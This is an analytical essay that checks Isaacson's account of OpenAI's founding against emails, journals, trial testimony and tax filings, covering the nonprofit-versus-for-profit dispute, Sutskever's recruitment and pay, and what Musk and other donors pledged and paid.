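The founders' discussions in 2017 suggest that none of them was firmly committed to a pure nonprofit. They had realised that AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing, and in July, Brockman noted Musk's view that a nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". Musk's lawyers later quoted him as wanting OpenAI to remain an "essentially" philanthropic endeavour. The fuller call notes from September, printed in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), record him asking how to "transition from non-profit" to such an endeavour as a "B-corp or C-corp or something", though he wanted the nonprofit to survive "in some form". (By a B-corp they meant a for-profit company with a stated public mission.) Musk asked for a majority of the shares, initial control and the job of chief executive, and had his wealth manager register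 a company. When Brockman and Sutskever objected that he could end up with absolute control over AGI, he told them to leave or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and Altman replied that he was still "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman's journal supports Musk's case much more. Local News Matters reports that in August he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" On 6 November he wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", that Musk could "correctly" say they hadn't been honest with him about it, and that converting the nonprofit without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI answers that the two never accepted Musk's demand to commit to the nonprofit, and so never lied to him. Musk still had reason to feel misled that autumn, but he had been ready to give up the pure nonprofit himself when he expected to control its replacement.

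Musk testified that he knew about these early talks but that Altman had reassured him OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, according to Reuters' *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print'* (2026). Altman's enthusiastic email gives that some support.

None of this is in Isaacson's adaptation for Time, which covers the 2018 break in three sentences. A reader would conclude that Altman turned to profit only after Musk left, because the adaptation doesn't mention that Musk had registered a for-profit company for OpenAI five months before leaving. Isaacson could have included the struggle for control without relying on the lawsuit, because Fortune (2023) reported in July, two months before the book came out, that Musk had proposed to take over and the other founders had refused.

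The later emails also make the break look less like a quarrel over principle. On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and that the only ways forward were to greatly expand OpenAI, Tesla's AI work, or both. Brockman replied that they should "try our best to remain a non-profit". Musk resigned in February. By OpenAI's account, he told the staff at a farewell meeting to pursue the billions they needed, and when OpenAI sent him its plan for a for-profit arm a year later, he asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in that arm.

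Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Musk had agreed about the amount, warning his former colleagues in December 2018 that several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

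## Recruiting Ilya Sutskever and paying for the lab

A few days before the founders announced OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever, the scientist they most wanted, still hadn't firmly agreed to leave Google. In 2012, at the University of Toronto, he had helped to build AlexNet, a neural network (a program that learns from examples) that recognised objects in photographs far better than its rivals. Experts often call AlexNet the "Big Bang of AI", according to Fortune (2025). Google hired Sutskever and AlexNet's other two creators, Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton, in 2013.

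Sutskever worked at Google Brain, a research team in California. Local News Matters wrongly places him at "Google Deep Mind", which would make him an employee of Hassabis. DeepMind was a separate lab until Google merged it with Brain in 2023.

A new lab needed someone of Sutskever's standing to attract other researchers. *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations* (Metz, 2018) quotes the head of an AI start-up on star scientists: "You are hiring everyone they attract". The founders were already relying on him. On 20 November 2015, Altman told Musk that the first three directors would be the two of them and Sutskever. Two days later, Brockman wrote that he, Altman and Sutskever were thinking about names for the lab. Sutskever was helping to plan a competitor to Google about three weeks before he gave his final answer.

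### Who persuaded him

Isaacson credits Musk and Altman with hiring Sutskever and leaves Brockman out. He then quotes Musk saying that Page was angry with him "for personally recruiting Ilya", as Thier reports. This is weak evidence of what Musk did, because even if he remembered the complaint correctly, it shows only whom Page blamed. Page would naturally have blamed Musk, a friend who used to stay at his house.

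Musk claimed more credit in November 2023, two months after the book came out. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it was "mostly Demis on one side and me on the other", and that Sutskever "went back and forth" before agreeing to join. *What Elon Musk has said about Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023) also quotes him calling it one of the toughest recruiting battles he had ever had. Altman has no role in this version. Musk's lawyers were more careful a few months later, describing him in his first lawsuit as "instrumental" in the hiring (Michigan Public, 2024).

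Brockman told the jury in May 2026 that he had been closely involved in recruiting Sutskever, who would commit to leaving Google and then waver. He said he spoke to Sutskever several times, pressed him as the launch approached, and got a yes in a last-minute text message. Brockman and Musk agree that Sutskever kept changing his mind but disagree about who did most to persuade him.

The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* include an exchange from the day of the launch, 11 December 2015. At 11:30 a.m., Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI. He said DeepMind's people had been "literally cornering people" at NIPS, a large AI conference. Musk wrote back, "Has Ilya come back with a solid yes?" He offered to call anyone who seemed uncertain and said this was his "absolute top priority". At 12:15, with the announcement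 due at 1:30, Altman replied that Sutskever was "committed committed" and had just given his word.

Musk had to ask, so he can't have obtained Sutskever's final yes himself. Altman's answer fits Brockman's story of a text message, although Altman doesn't say who heard from Sutskever. Musk may still have done the persuading. He wrote that he was happy to call people "personally too", which may mean that he had already called Sutskever.

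Sutskever testified on 11 May 2026. AP (2026) reported that he had admired Musk as an entrepreneur early on, and Wang (2026) reported in *Musk v. Altman live updates* that Musk had pushed him outside his comfort zone. Neither reports him saying who persuaded him to join OpenAI. Altman testified the next day, and AP's account of his testimony doesn't cover Sutskever's hiring either. In September 2023, before the lawsuit, Altman had called Musk "a talent magnet" whose abilities were very helpful in the early days.

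Isaacson is right that Musk mattered in recruiting Sutskever, but his account is too narrow. Musk's involvement probably made the lab look serious to Sutskever, who was giving up a safe and very well-paid job, while Brockman seems to have done much of the recruiting.

Musk has also given two accounts of how the hiring affected his friendship with Page. He told Fridman that "the key moment was recruiting Ilya Sutskever", which agrees with what he told Isaacson. But he has called Page's "specieist" insult "the last straw". Both could have contributed, since the quarrel and the hiring were probably only five months apart. Musk told Isaacson that he answered Page's anger by saying OpenAI wouldn't have been necessary if Page hadn't been "so cavalier about AI safety". He introduced this with "And I was like", so it isn't clear whether he said it to Page.

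### The $1.9 million

As Thier relays the book's account, Musk and Altman lured Sutskever with a $1.9 million salary and a starting bonus. The figure almost certainly comes from OpenAI's tax return for 2016, which OpenAI had to make public because it was a nonprofit. Metz reported in April 2018 that, according to the return, OpenAI had paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million that year, including his signing bonus. It was therefore wrong to call the whole sum a salary and add a bonus on top.

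The return also shows what Sutskever received during 2016, which may differ from what the founders offered him in December 2015. They usually offered researchers far less. On 22 November Brockman sent Musk the template he was using, with a salary of $175,000 and a 0.25 per cent interest in each group of start-ups that YC backed while the researcher worked at the lab. When Altman heard about DeepMind's counteroffers, he asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised each salary by $100,000, to $275,000, and asked the researchers to promise to ignore any counteroffer.

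In February 2016 Brockman listed himself, Sutskever and the engineer Trevor Blackwell as "special cases", without saying what they earned. Sutskever may have had a better deal from the start. His pay may also have gone up later that month, after Musk told Brockman, "Let's go higher", and approved "whatever it takes" to hire the best people. Ian Goodfellow, another Google researcher, certainly got more than the founding team's terms, which Brockman had planned to give him. The tax return shows that he received more than $800,000 in 2016, although he joined only in March.

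The word "lured" is more misleading than the number. Sutskever told Metz that he had "turned down offers for multiple times the dollar amount I accepted at OpenAI". At the trial he said he had declined $6 million a year at Google, about three times what OpenAI paid him in 2016. (Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that followed the trial, describes this as an offer to work for DeepMind, which is possible given the counteroffers.) Both statements are Sutskever's own, but Brockman's email of February 2016 supports them. In it, he wondered what Goodfellow would do if Google began "throwing around the numbers they threw at Ilya".

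So Sutskever apparently gave up about two-thirds of what he could have earned. His remark to Metz was published five years before the biography, and Isaacson's readers would have learned something important from it about why people joined. Other recruits made similar choices. Brockman wrote that Facebook's AI lab had verbally offered one of them, Wojciech, about $1.25 million a year.

Sutskever was still expensive for a small charity. OpenAI spent about $11 million in its first year, more than $7 million of it on pay and benefits. It employed 52 people in 2016, and Sutskever received roughly a quarter of that $7 million.

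Musk had helped recruit staff for OpenAI, but he later hired from it too. By OpenAI's account, he asked the lab in early 2017 to send a team to help fix Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Sutskever, Brockman, Scott Gray and Andrej Karpathy spent considerable time on it, and Musk then hired Karpathy for Tesla.

### The billion-dollar pledge

Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. When Brockman sent Musk a draft of the launch announcement on 22 November, Musk replied that they needed "a much bigger number" to avoid "sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment. "This is real", he wrote. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

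Musk therefore chose the $1 billion figure largely for how it would sound, and his promise in a private email made it plausible. In December OpenAI announced that its donors had "committed $1 billion", but that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years.

OpenAI (2025) told the court, citing its tax filings, that it had received about $133.2 million in donations between 2016 and 2020, much less than $1 billion. Read literally, Musk's promise would have obliged him to provide the remaining $867 million or so. But he hadn't said when the money was due, and the lab could not have sensibly spent a billion dollars in its first two years.

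### Who paid

Isaacson writes that Thiel and Hoffman joined Musk in funding the lab, but he gives no amounts. Brockman named the same three men and YC co-founder Jessica Livingston as donors in an early email asking Marissa Mayer, then head of Yahoo, for money. He added that he was donating $100,000 himself. He didn't end up giving it, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, so being named as a donor doesn't prove that someone paid.

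The evidence for Hoffman is better. In its 2024 post about Musk, OpenAI wrote that Hoffman covered salaries and running costs when Musk withheld money in late 2017, but it didn't say how much he paid. It has published nothing similar about Thiel. OpenAI's 2025 court motion may include the amounts, but the breakdown of donations is blacked out in the public copy. Isaacson may well be right about both men, but his sentence doesn't distinguish large donors from small ones.

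Musk's own figures for his donations to OpenAI have fallen over time. In March 2023 he claimed to have donated $100 million, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk fumes over OpenAI becoming '$30B market cap for-profit'*. In his lawsuit a year later, he put the total at more than $44 million between 2016 and 2020. By January 2026 his lawyers were claiming about $38 million, which they called 60 per cent of OpenAI's early seed funding, according to The News. The judge used the same figure that month in the order reproduced by FindLaw. The Republic reported $40 million, plus four Tesla vehicles.

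| Donor | Promised | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| All donors together | $1 billion | About $133.2 million from 2016 to 2020 (OpenAI) |
| Musk | Whatever the others didn't provide | About $38 million (FindLaw); less than $45 million (OpenAI) |
| Everyone except Musk | No separate figure | More than $90 million (OpenAI) |
| Hoffman | No public figure | Amount not public; covered salaries and running costs in late 2017 (OpenAI) |
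| Thiel | No public figure | Amount not public |
| Brockman | $100,000 | Did not give the promised sum |

By these numbers, Musk gave less than a third of what the nonprofit raised. That seems to contradict Brockman's notes from November 2017, in which Musk complains that he "didn't expect to be 70% of the cash contributions" and that there were "all these names on the website and they haven't contributed". He also mentioned that Dustin Moskovitz had donated, so he was not claiming to be the only donor.

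Both figures can be right, because they describe different dates. Excluding office rent, Musk had given about $25 million by then. If this was 70 per cent of the cash, everybody else had given only about $11 million. The others' total later passed $90 million, so most of their money must have come after Musk complained. OpenAI's account supports this, since it describes Musk congratulating the team on a successful fundraising round in mid-January 2018.

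AP's description of OpenAI as a nonprofit "funded primarily by Musk" is therefore fair for its first two years but wrong for the period up to 2020 as a whole. Wang quotes a 2022 text in which Musk exaggerated more, telling Altman that he had "provided almost all the funding". But Isaacson is right to emphasize Musk's money in the founding itself, and he could have made the point more strongly by saying how little the others had paid at first.

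### When Musk stopped

The judge's order says that Musk gave $5 million a quarter "from 2016 to 2017" and paid $12.7 million for OpenAI's offices between September 2016 and September 2020. He can't have made the quarterly payment throughout both years, because eight payments would come to $40 million, more than the $38 million he gave in total. Subtracting the rent from that total leaves about $25 million, enough for about five payments.

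The money that OpenAI says Musk withheld in late 2017, during the dispute over control, was for running the lab. He kept paying the rent for more than two and a half years after leaving the board in February 2018. At the trial, Musk said that after his co-founders reassured him OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, he "continued to donate over $10 million", according to *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's court battle*. Three years' rent would have come to about $9.5 million, so he probably meant mostly the rent.

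OpenAI's lawyers argued before the trial that Musk had never made a cash donation to OpenAI. He first gave through YC.org, a charity that passed money to OpenAI until the lab had its own tax-exempt status. He then used donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction but only let them recommend where the money goes. This mattered to whether Musk had the right to sue, but the money still came from him, and the judge described him in an order as one of the lab's largest donors from the start.

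Altman testified that Musk had "not come through on his promises" and had left the company in a very difficult place. Altman has the better case on the pledge, because Musk had promised to cover any shortfall and then stopped his regular payments when the lab still needed them for salaries. It is less certain how much harm this did. In November 2017, while working out what to tell Musk, Brockman wrote in his journal that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster".

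By then, the people around Musk didn't expect him to pay for OpenAI's next stage. Brockman took notes on a conversation with Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison to OpenAI, about how a nonprofit could raise billions. He wrote that "of course E isn't going to put personal money on the line" because Musk wouldn't give up on Mars. Brockman wondered why not, if Musk really believed that AGI would come first and change everything.
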